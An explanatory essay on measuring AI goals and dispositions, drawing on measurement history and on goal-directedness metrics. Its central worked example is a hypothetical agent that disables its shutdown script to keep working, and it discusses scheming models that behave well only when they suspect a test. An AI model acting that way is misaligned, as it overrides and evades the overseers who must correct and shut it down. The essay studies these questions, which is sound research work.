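# Why the goals and dispositions of AI systems have no agreed measurement

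## What a measured quantity is, and why prediction beyond tests needs one

Measuring the goals and dispositions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means trying to find out, by procedures that other people can repeat, what the system tends to do and what outcomes, if any, it acts to bring about. A disposition is a tendency to behave in some way under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody drops it. A goal is an outcome that a system supposedly acts to bring about, but there is dispute over what makes it true that a system has a goal. Developers and governments care about both because a system inclined to deceive its operators or resist shutdown might do harm in circumstances that no test had covered. Researchers have tried many ways to measure both and have not settled on one.

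Most of this work concerns language models, programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it. Developers produce a model's behaviour by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well. Because they don't write the behaviour line by line, nobody can look up the model's goals in its code. Software around the model can give it tools and a memory, and let it take many steps in a row. Engineers call this software a scaffold and the model inside it an agent. Evaluators also distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its propensity, or disposition. For example, a model may be able to lie convincingly but rarely do so.

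Suppose a seismic engineer predicts that in an earthquake of a certain size, the ground under a planned hospital will reach a peak acceleration of 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration of a falling body. If such an earthquake happens, any competent team with the right instrument at the site can check the prediction. Now suppose a developer predicts that a new model will not want to deceive its users. No such instrument exists for this prediction. Two teams could watch the model give the same false answer and disagree about whether it wanted to deceive or simply made a mistake, and no agreed procedure would show which team was right.

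### Ground acceleration and explosive yield

The engineer's instrument is an accelerograph, which senses and records acceleration, as described in the Center for Engineering Strong Motion Data's *Frequently Asked Questions About Strong Motion*. NPTEL's *Strong Motion and Estimation of Seismic Hazard*, a set of Indian course notes for engineers, defines peak ground acceleration as the largest absolute value in that record, so finding it takes very little judgment. According to the same notes, however, peak ground acceleration is not a very good guide to how much damage the shaking will do. A quantity can therefore be easy to measure without being the one we most want to know.

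Building codes have also used a related quantity called effective peak acceleration. According to the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Hazards 201*, it has "no clear physical definition", and the staff who drew up a set of seismic provisions in 1978 adopted it as a construct for the code. Engineers can use it to design buildings, but they can't check its value against an accelerograph recording.

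Philosophers have reached little consensus on how to define measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. For practical purposes, a measured quantity needs a procedure that others can carry out, a unit or scale, a known error, and a rule for what the numbers mean (60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero of that scale is arbitrary). Procedures that work in different ways must also agree, since that is the best reason to think a number describes the object and not some quirk of the instrument. The encyclopedia also distinguishes a reading, which is a state of the instrument, such as digits on a display or ticks on a questionnaire, from a result, which is a claim about the object with an uncertainty attached. Inferring a result from a reading requires assumptions about how the instrument works.

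Explosive yield, the energy that a bomb releases, shows all of this at work, and some of the mess too. Its unit is the kiloton (kt), the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. At Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, the main procedure was radiochemistry. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, set out the reasoning. Every plutonium atom in the bomb either split or survived. If a sample of debris holds the traces of $F$ fissions and $P$ surviving plutonium atoms, the efficiency $E$ of the bomb and the yield $Y$ of its plutonium in kilotons are

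$$E = \frac{F}{P + F}, \qquad Y = 18.2 \times M \times E$$

where $M$ is the mass of plutonium in kilograms. Trinity used about 6 kg, so complete fission would have given roughly 109 kt. Since only a ratio matters, nobody has to collect all the debris; a small sample will do, provided it contains both ingredients in their true proportion. That proviso caused most of the trouble. Substances condense out of a fireball at different rates, and in 1945 the efficiency varied by about 20 percent from sample to sample.

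The official yield was 18.6 kt in 1945 and 21 kt from 1963 (Hutterer 2022, *Revising Trinity*). Selby and colleagues later examined thirteen pieces of trinitite, the glass that formed when the explosion melted the desert sand. The short-lived zirconium that chemists had counted in 1945 had since decayed into molybdenum, shifting the natural proportions of that element's isotopes by a few hundredths of a percent, which modern instruments can detect. They estimated the yield at 24.8 kt, give or take 2. If the 21 kt figure has an error of 10 percent, as they assume, the two ranges just overlap. They proposed replacing 21 kt with their estimate, but the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, lists 21 kt as the Energy Department's official estimate and calls 24.8 kt unofficial.

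Others estimated the yield of the same explosion from its blast. The physicist Enrico Fermi, ten miles from the tower, dropped scraps of paper as the shock wave passed, saw them shift by about 2.5 metres, and put the yield at 10 kt. *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs how he may have done it and points out that his estimate was a lower bound, because energy that left the fireball as heat, light and nuclear radiation never entered the blast wave. G. I. Taylor modelled the blast as energy released at a single point and got 16.8 kt, according to *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test* (2024). *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions* (Malik, 1985) gives 20.8 kt from the growth of the fireball and 20.3 kt from radiochemistry.

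The yield estimates range from 10 to 25 kt, which is weak agreement, but people can find out why they differ. The most recent example is *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026). Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon counted the gamma rays from caesium and plutonium in four pieces of trinitite bought from a mineral dealer, and got 9.1 kt, with an error of 4.5, against the official 21. Part of the gap arises because their method detects almost nothing except fissions in the plutonium core. On the breakdown they accept, the core supplied only about 14.5 kt, and the rest came from the uranium casing around it. They also assumed that caesium settled into the trinitite in the same proportion as plutonium, although caesium is more volatile, and they say this lowers their figure.

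Seismologists have gone further and quantified their own errors. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described how they estimated the yield of underground nuclear tests from three measures of the seismic waves. At the Nevada test site, the best measure was accurate to within a factor of 1.45 at the 95 percent confidence level, and the other two to within factors of 1.74 and 2.13. Because the random errors were statistically independent, a weighted average of the three reduced the factor to 1.33. For a test estimated at 150 kilotons, the 95 percent range would then be about 113 to 200 kilotons.

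### How temperature became a quantity

Temperature now seems as well established a quantity as length, but it wasn't in the eighteenth century. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on philosopher of science Hasok Chang's book of the same name, reproduces a comparison of thermometers filled with three different liquids. Each thermometer reads 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with even divisions between.

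| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three instruments work properly. In a lukewarm bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26, and repeating the test the next day gives the same readings. They differ because the three liquids do not expand in proportion to one another.

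Chang calls the difficulty of finding out which liquid gives the true temperature the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). Someone wants to know a quantity X, the temperature, but cannot observe it directly. They observe Y instead, the height of a column of liquid, and infer X from it using the law that connects the two, X = f(Y). To discover that law by experiment, they would have to record values of Y alongside values of X, but to get the values of X they would need a thermometer they already trusted. One could let each liquid define its own temperature, which is roughly what philosophers call operationalism, but most of the scientists involved wanted to know which liquid was right.

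In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to escape this circularity by mixing water. The temperatures of freezing and boiling water were fixed by definition, so he reasoned that equal amounts of each should make a mixture exactly halfway between. On his scale of 0 to 80, the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his test assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any point on the scale, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer. John Dalton rejected the assumption in 1808 and argued that the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc supposed. René-Just Haüy had argued a few years earlier that it was lower. Both reasoned from theories of "caloric", a fluid once thought to be the substance of heat.

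Henri Victor Regnault, whose results date from 1847, required much less. A thing cannot have two temperatures at once, so if a type of thermometer reads correctly, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Regnault called this comparability, and mercury thermometers lacked it. Those made with different kinds of glass agreed at 100 degrees, as they had to, but diverged above it. When an air thermometer read 350, mercury in one sort of crystal read 360.5 and mercury in ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers, which use the pressure of trapped air, met the requirement. Regnault filled two of them with air at quite different densities, and they never differed by more than about 0.3 of a degree, up to nearly 340. Not all gases did as well. A thermometer that NYU's notes describe as filled with sulfuric acid differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around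 320.

This test is attractive because it needs no theory of heat, only the principle that a real property has a single value in a given situation. But comparability can only rule out thermometers, not prove that one that passes is right. If two kinds had each passed while disagreeing with one another, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them. The air thermometer also relied on mercury thermometers to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate, because the tubes held so little air that an error there could hardly matter. On Chang's account, science gets out of this circle through repeated improvement. People use a rough standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the rough one.

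### Predicting where nobody has tested

A measured quantity matters most when a prediction goes beyond the conditions in which anyone has checked it. The Trinity test in New Mexico used a plutonium bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later used uranium and worked on a different principle, which had never been tested in a nuclear explosion. Malik lists a design prediction of 15 kt for its yield. This was hard to check afterwards because the film of the fireball came out of the developing machine without an image. Investigators instead estimated the yield from pressure gauges dropped by parachute (16 kt), the depth of charring in the cypress wood of a rooftop shrine (15 kt), the radiation dose stored in roof tiles (17 kt) and blast-damaged objects (12 kt). Some of the other estimates are scaled from the yield at Nagasaki, so they are not fully independent. Still, Malik settled on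 15 kt, with an outside limit of error of 20 percent. Because "kiloton" meant the same thing in Hiroshima as in New Mexico, these measurements could have shown that the prediction for the new design was wrong.

During the cold war, an extrapolation of this kind did go wrong. American seismologists had learned from explosions in Nevada how the size of a seismic signal relates to the size of the explosion, and they applied the same formula to Soviet tests. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and weakens seismic waves more than the cooler rock under the Soviet sites. Without a correction, the Office of Technology Assessment explained, most Soviet explosions looked considerably larger than they were. This mattered because a 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kt. The US government revised its correction several times, and by 1988 the two countries had agreed to measure explosions at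 each other's sites, where an independent method could confirm the yields.

People could discover that the Nevada formula was wrong about the Soviet tests because "yield" meant the energy of the explosion, which other methods could also estimate. If "yield" had meant only the number the formula produced, a formula calibrated in one place could not have been wrong in another.

The developer's prediction about the model has weaker support. Suppose the developer runs the model through a hundred conversations in which lying would be to its advantage, and it lies in three. A second run also gives three. Psychologists would call this test reliable, meaning that repeated or parallel measurements give about the same result. But a steady score does not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Mercury thermometers made of different glass can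 each give consistent readings and still disagree with each other. The three lies may have been misunderstandings, or the other ninety-seven conversations may have been too obviously a test. Suppose the model is then given a scaffold, access to a company's email and a week to work, and the developer predicts that it will rarely deceive anyone there either. If "deceive" only means a high score in the hundred conversations, the prediction has no content for the new setting. If it means something more, someone has to specify what it means and how an outsider would check it.

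Some predictions can be checked without a number. For example, anyone who can see the log files can check the prediction "This model will leave the log files alone when told to." But that prediction covers only log files. People use words like "want" because a statement about what a model wants would also cover emails, bank transfers and situations that nobody anticipated.

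## Deciding what "the model wants X" is supposed to mean

To measure what a model wants, researchers first have to define "wants." Researchers and philosophers use at least five definitions, and the same system can want X under one definition but not under another.

A developer gives an agent fifty reports to write and tells it to finish all of them. The agent can also see and edit a script that will shut it down at noon, before it can finish. In 12 of 100 runs, the agent disables the script and keeps writing. In the other 88, it leaves the script alone and is shut down. In a separate conversation, the developer asks the model whether it minds being shut down, and it says it doesn't. The developer then changes the instruction to "finish as many reports as you can", and in another 100 runs the agent never edits the script. Does the model want to avoid shutdown?

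### Five definitions

Many evaluators would take "the model wants X" to describe how often the model does X in specified situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes this as current practice for propensities such as social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defends a version of it that defines a model's traits by its behavioural tendencies, without reference to its internal states. For example, a model's truthfulness can be the percentage of questions it answers truthfully.

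On this definition the agent disables the script 12 percent of the time, though with only 100 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 20 percent. A bigger problem is that the rate depends on how often the test uses each version of the instruction. It would be 6 percent if the developer used both equally often, and nearly 11 percent if nine runs in ten used the original. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to single scores in general because the scores depend on the mixture of situations in the test. They also point out that such scores can confuse propensity with capability, since an agent unable to edit the script would score zero even if it were inclined to disable it. They propose estimating an underlying trait from many test items instead.

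An economist might treat the same runs as choices and fit a utility function to them. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Since the agent does not choose the same way every time, the economist needs a model of noisy choice. A common one is

$$P(\text{disable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,u_{\text{leave}} - u_{\text{disable}}}}$$

where $u_{\text{leave}}$ and $u_{\text{disable}}$ are the utilities of leaving the script alone and disabling it. With a probability of 0.12, the difference between them is $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2, in favour of leaving it alone. So the agent prefers shutdown, which is not what someone alarmed by the 12 runs would expect to hear. But the only way to stay on was to tamper with a file. The agent might like staying on and dislike tampering even more, and the developer would have to offer it a way of staying on without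 tampering to find out.

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett ties wanting to prediction and describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. If someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, we can't rely on its design and have to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We ask what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

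Dennett holds that if we can reliably predict something's behaviour over a wide range of cases by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then it really does have them. He calls this method the intentional stance and applies it to people, clams and chess computers, and more modestly to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Some people think that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can get right or wrong. Others think it is more like having style, where the answer depends on what you are interested in. Dennett draws on both views, arguing that beliefs are objective but that we can detect them only by taking the intentional stance, and confirm them only by how well the predictions turn out.

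Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a similar view, interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They argue that this would make sense of cases where a model seems to refer to something new, which are hard to explain if language models only transmit existing content, as photocopiers do. Even very simple creatures could have desires in this sense, and having them would not imply consciousness.

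Taking the intentional stance, if the agent simply wanted to stay on, we would expect it to disable the script most of the time, whatever the wording, and it doesn't. A better guess is that it wants to follow its instructions and occasionally interprets "finish all" as overriding the script. We would then expect some tampering under the original instruction and none under the new one. But this guess was made after the results were known, so it still has to correctly predict what the agent does in a situation the developer has not yet tried.

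On this account the agent may still try to stay on, as a means to something else. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, make this idea precise. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be just as good for the agent. One of their examples is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he still would. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. In symbols, let $\pi$ be what the agent does, $\pi'$ an alternative, $U$ its utility and $O$ the outcome. Then the main condition is

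$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi',\ O \text{ guaranteed}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value. (A further condition excludes outcomes that are not needed to make this true, so that side effects don't count.) Suppose finishing the reports is worth 1 to the agent and nothing else is worth anything. Disabling the script gives it 1 and leaving the script alone gives it 0. But if it were sure to stay on anyway, leaving the script alone would also give it 1. So it disables the script with the intention of staying on, even though staying on has no value to it in itself. Their own example is a robot that resists shutdown in order to fetch coffee.

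Observers don't usually know a system's utilities, so Ward, MacDermott and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that the user might be having a heart attack, and asked whether to chew aspirin. It told the user to seek emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which they take as evidence that it had intended the user to get help. The developer could try something similar by telling the agent that the script won't run. But the test is only guaranteed to match the definition for an agent that makes the best choice under every change to its environment, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit that description.

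Many people use "want" in a stronger sense, to mean a state inside the system that causes the behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. It should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs, fit with the system's other beliefs, appear across different subjects and help produce the output. Desires would need their own conditions. As their title suggests, Friedman and Duede think researchers who look inside a model still need evidence from its behaviour.

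The 200 runs do not show whether the agent has such a state. Researchers might find one that tracks the approaching shutdown, and learn that suppressing it stops the tampering. If the same state was also active in the 88 runs without tampering, but something else outweighed it, then the agent wanted to avoid shutdown all 100 times and acted on it 12 times. It might still want to avoid shutdown after the rewording. Or researchers might find no state that tracks shutdown, only one that tracks unfinished reports.

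Finally, one could ask the model what it wants and accept its answer. Dennett counts people's unforced statements as the best evidence of what they desire. He also warns that language can make desires look more exact than they are, as when a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Some definitions of attitudes such as belief include what the model says. Ward, Yang and colleagues quote one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which says that a language model believes a claim if, among other things, it consistently outputs that claim when asked directly. A matching definition of desire would imply that the agent does not want to avoid shutdown, provided it keeps saying that it doesn't mind being shut down. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would object that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions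 lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these. If they are right, a model that outputs "I don't mind being shut down" is not reporting anything.

| Definition of "wants to avoid shutdown" | Answer under "finish all" | Answer under "finish as many as you can" |
|---|---|---|
| How often it disables the script | 12 percent of the time | Never, in 100 runs |
| Utility function fitted to its choices | No, it prefers shutdown to tampering | No, by a wider margin |
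| Goal that best predicts its behaviour | Sometimes, as a means of following instructions | No, it can follow them without staying on |
| Internal state that causes its behaviour | Unknown until someone looks inside | Unknown, and the state may still be there |
| What it reports | No, it doesn't mind | No, unless its answer changes too |

Real models raise the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether language models would produce better work to bring about outcomes they had reported preferring when choosing between pairs, such as different numbers of lives saved. The quality of their work changed when the prompt urged them to try harder, so they could vary it, but it did not change when better work would bring about a preferred outcome. The models' answers showed preferences that this test did not detect in their effort.

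The effect of the rewording is also hard to interpret. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues ran into a similar problem with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, their test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was certain. They suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, or it may have understood all along and put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness once it saw the name. Similarly, the runs don't show whether the developer's new instruction cleared up a misunderstanding or changed what the agent was trying to do.

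### Whether the procedures measure one thing

The same problem arises with "scheming", the usual word for an AI system pretending to cooperate while it pursues aims its developers would reject. One laboratory might test for scheming by counting how often a model secretly breaks rules in staged tasks, while another might search the model's written reasoning for plans to deceive. If a model passed the first test but failed the second, the laboratories would have the same options as with thermometers that disagree. They could say they are measuring different things, agree to use one test, or try to find out which test is wrong.

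Operationalism, the view that they are measuring different things, comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise new gauges and ask what "pressure" meant beyond the old gauges' range. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". If two sets of operations differ, so do the concepts, and strictly speaking each needs its own name. The length of a house, measured by laying a rod along it repeatedly, is then a different concept from the distance to the moon, measured by timing a beam of light. Bridgman allowed people to keep one name if two procedures gave the same numbers whenever both could be used, but only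 for practical convenience.

An operationalist would say that the laboratories have no disagreement. One has measured secret rule-breaking in staged tasks, the other has measured deceptive plans in written reasoning, and each should say so instead of using the word "scheming". This discipline is useful because it would stop a developer from moving without comment from "the model says it doesn't mind shutdown" to "the model won't resist shutdown". But Bridgman also accepted that concepts defined this way have no meaning in regions that experiments have not reached, and that any statement about those regions is a loose extrapolation that future experiments must justify. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know how a model will behave where nobody has tested it.

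Carl Hempel objected that if each measuring procedure defined its own concept, concepts of length, temperature and everything else would multiply without end, whereas one of the aims of science is a simple and unified account of the world. With language models this would happen quickly, since changing a few words in the instruction arguably creates a new procedure. Psychology already offers many concepts. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, provide test items for 28 propensities, and treat "need for power" (seeking personal impact or control) as separate from "power" as a value (treating status and control as desirable ends). They separate the two because researchers who study humans do, and say that nobody has yet shown whether the distinction holds for artificial agents.

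Donald Gillies raised the other objection, that if a procedure defines a term, as a formula defines "yield", the procedure cannot be mistaken. The laboratory with the staged tasks could not have missed any scheming, because scheming would be whatever its tasks detected.

In 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman himself admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He also accepted theoretical concepts that connect with measurement only indirectly, such as the stress inside a solid body. By 1953 he was complaining that operationalism was a "Frankenstein" that had got away from him, and that he had only ever recommended the habit of analysing science in terms of what people do. Some psychologists used the idea more modestly. In experiments on rats, Edward Tolman defined hunger by the time since the animal's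 last meal. He didn't deny that hunger was also a feeling, but he needed something he could control. Later psychologists treated such definitions as provisional and partial statements of what they would count as evidence for the thing they were studying. An evaluator can use the shutdown runs in the same way, as a sign of resistance to shutdown that other evidence might outweigh.

Conventionalists would tell the two laboratories to pick a test and stick to it. Even physicists have some freedom to choose how they define a quantity. Bridgman noted that Einstein chose his operations for judging whether distant events are simultaneous because they were convenient and simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a stranger example from the same book. A driver could define speed as the number of milestones passed per hour on the dashboard clock. If special relativity is correct, light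 would then have infinite speed, because a clock travelling that fast would not advance. This definition is not false, though it makes some things simpler and others more awkward.

A regulator could likewise rule that "scheming" means failing a particular set of staged tasks. Laboratories could then compare their results, and a developer could not switch to an easier test after a bad score. But "scheming" would be a construct, like effective peak acceleration, and "this model does not scheme" would mean only that the model had passed those tasks. The danger is that people would take the phrase in its ordinary sense.

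Realists think that there is a fact about whether the model schemes, and that at least one laboratory has got it wrong. Most people talk about temperature this way. On this view, it makes sense to try to improve a test, and a measurement in one setting can bear on another because both concern the same property. But someone has to show that there is such a single property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman held that this unity has to be demonstrated, not assumed. At a minimum, different procedures should agree, and even that agreement might be a coincidence. A realist must also be prepared to find that the model has no such property, or that "scheming" lumps together several unrelated tendencies.

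Realism is especially attractive here because scheming involves concealment. A model that was hiding its aims might behave well whenever it suspected a test, so people who worry about scheming want to be able to say that a model could pass every test and still be scheming. Neither a strict operationalist nor a conventionalist who has defined scheming as failing the test can say that. A realist can, but risks holding a view that no result could count against. To avoid this, the realist has to specify in advance some behavior that would distinguish a scheming model from an honest one.

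## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Anyone can check a claim about a system's goal by working out what behaviour the goal predicts and comparing that with what the system does. This is how Dennett would confirm that the system has the goal. Several research groups have tried to express how well a goal predicts behaviour as a number, and most call the number goal-directedness.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

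*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains its measure with the example of a mouse and a block of cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be to the mouse's left or right, and the mouse sees where it is before moving left or right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and the measure is used to score how goal-directed it is.

The first step is to build a causal model in which the position of the cheese affects which way the mouse moves, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The next step is to label the move as a decision and propose a utility function for it, here +1 for getting the cheese and -1 for missing it.

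A utility function alone does not predict how an imperfect cheese-seeker would behave. A perfect one would never miss, so on the simplest reading a single mistake would refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility the mouse could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A mouse could get the cheese 80 percent of the time by always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60 percent of the time on the right, whereas the most random policy with that success rate gets it 80 percent of the time on both sides. Using the most random policy therefore requires no assumptions about the mouse beyond how successful it is. This randomness is called entropy, so the measure is named maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

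The last step is to find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour, and how much better it does than chance. If $\pi$ is the actual policy and $\pi^*$ ranges over the most random policies for the utility function $U$, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi^*(d_t \mid x_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

where $d_t$ is the action the system takes at decision $t$, $x_t$ is what it observes beforehand, and $n_t$ is the number of actions open to it. The logarithms are natural ones, so the unit is the nat.

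For this mouse, the best predictor is the policy that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. On average, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's move is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A coin flip gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.69 - 0.50 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable from its goal and scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats, so the goal gives each move twice the probability that a coin flip would.

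MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if someone adds a constant to the utilities or multiplies them all by the same nonzero number. This matters because utilities of +2 and -2 describe the same preferences as +1 and -1. The usual formula for noisy choice, applied directly to the utilities, would predict the perfect mouse better if they were doubled. MEG avoids this problem by also searching over how consistently the mouse picks the better option. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, as a mouse would for tomorrow's weather.

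But multiplying by a negative number doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out, and say it fits the idea that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeded or failed by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

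Without that minus sign, people could badly misread a safety report. If we treat each run as one choice between two actions, the agent that disabled its shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs scores about 0.33 nats for the goal of staying on, which is higher than the 80 percent mouse's score for cheese. If the agent had never disabled the script, its score would have been higher still, at 0.69 nats.

MEG also can't always distinguish an end from a means. Suppose disabling the script affects the reports only by keeping the agent on. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one, provided the evaluator searches over all the utility functions for each. The agent would then look at least as goal-directed about staying on as about finishing reports, even if it cared only about the reports. MacDermott and colleagues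 see this as an advantage, because an evaluator can find evidence that a system is pursuing a distant outcome without having to observe that outcome.

### Why scores from different tasks don't compare

The highest possible MEG score is the sum of $\ln n_t$ over all the decisions, so it grows with the size of the problem. If the 80 percent mouse faces the same choice ten times, it scores about 1.9 nats, while the perfect mouse, facing it once, scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is goal-directed and not random. Ten choices give more evidence than one, so the less reliable mouse can score nearly three times as high without wanting cheese that much more.

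Dividing each score by its maximum would fix this example, giving the first mouse 0.28 and the second 1. It would not make tasks comparable in general, because the score also depends on how easy the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal in one corner without being blown over a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four, and at each width scored a policy that was optimal for that goal. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The agent behaved perfectly each time, but its success is weaker evidence that it was trying to reach the goal when more policies do well.

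Another version of the measure searches for whichever utility function best predicts the behaviour. Its scores stayed between about 32 and 35 however wide the goal was. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of only those squares predicted its path better than the official goal did.

Choosing the variables is harder for language models. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. Someone has to choose outcomes in the world instead, such as whether the agent is still running at one o'clock, and can miss a goal they didn't think to include. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment, and may take too much computation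 when the environment is large.

### Separating effort from ability

The 80 percent mouse may have a poor sense of smell and be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG mix up how hard a system tries with how capable it is. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal that it has been given. Their formula is

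$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where $R$ is performance on the task and $R_{\text{best}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of the capabilities it has. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than random. A score above 1 would mean that the evaluators had underestimated the model's capabilities.

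The hard part is finding $R_{\text{best}}$. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that split into smaller ones, tested the model on each part separately, and calculated how well it should do when it combined them. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. They added its errors from that test to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task and worked out which two blocks the model would have picked. They repeated this 10,000 times.

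With four blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. If the model's measuring skill should get it to an average of 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.35 cm, its score is (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.75.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced its action with a random one 20 percent of the time and sometimes interrupted with a passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task added the noisy measuring to all of this. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

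Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they got lower scores.

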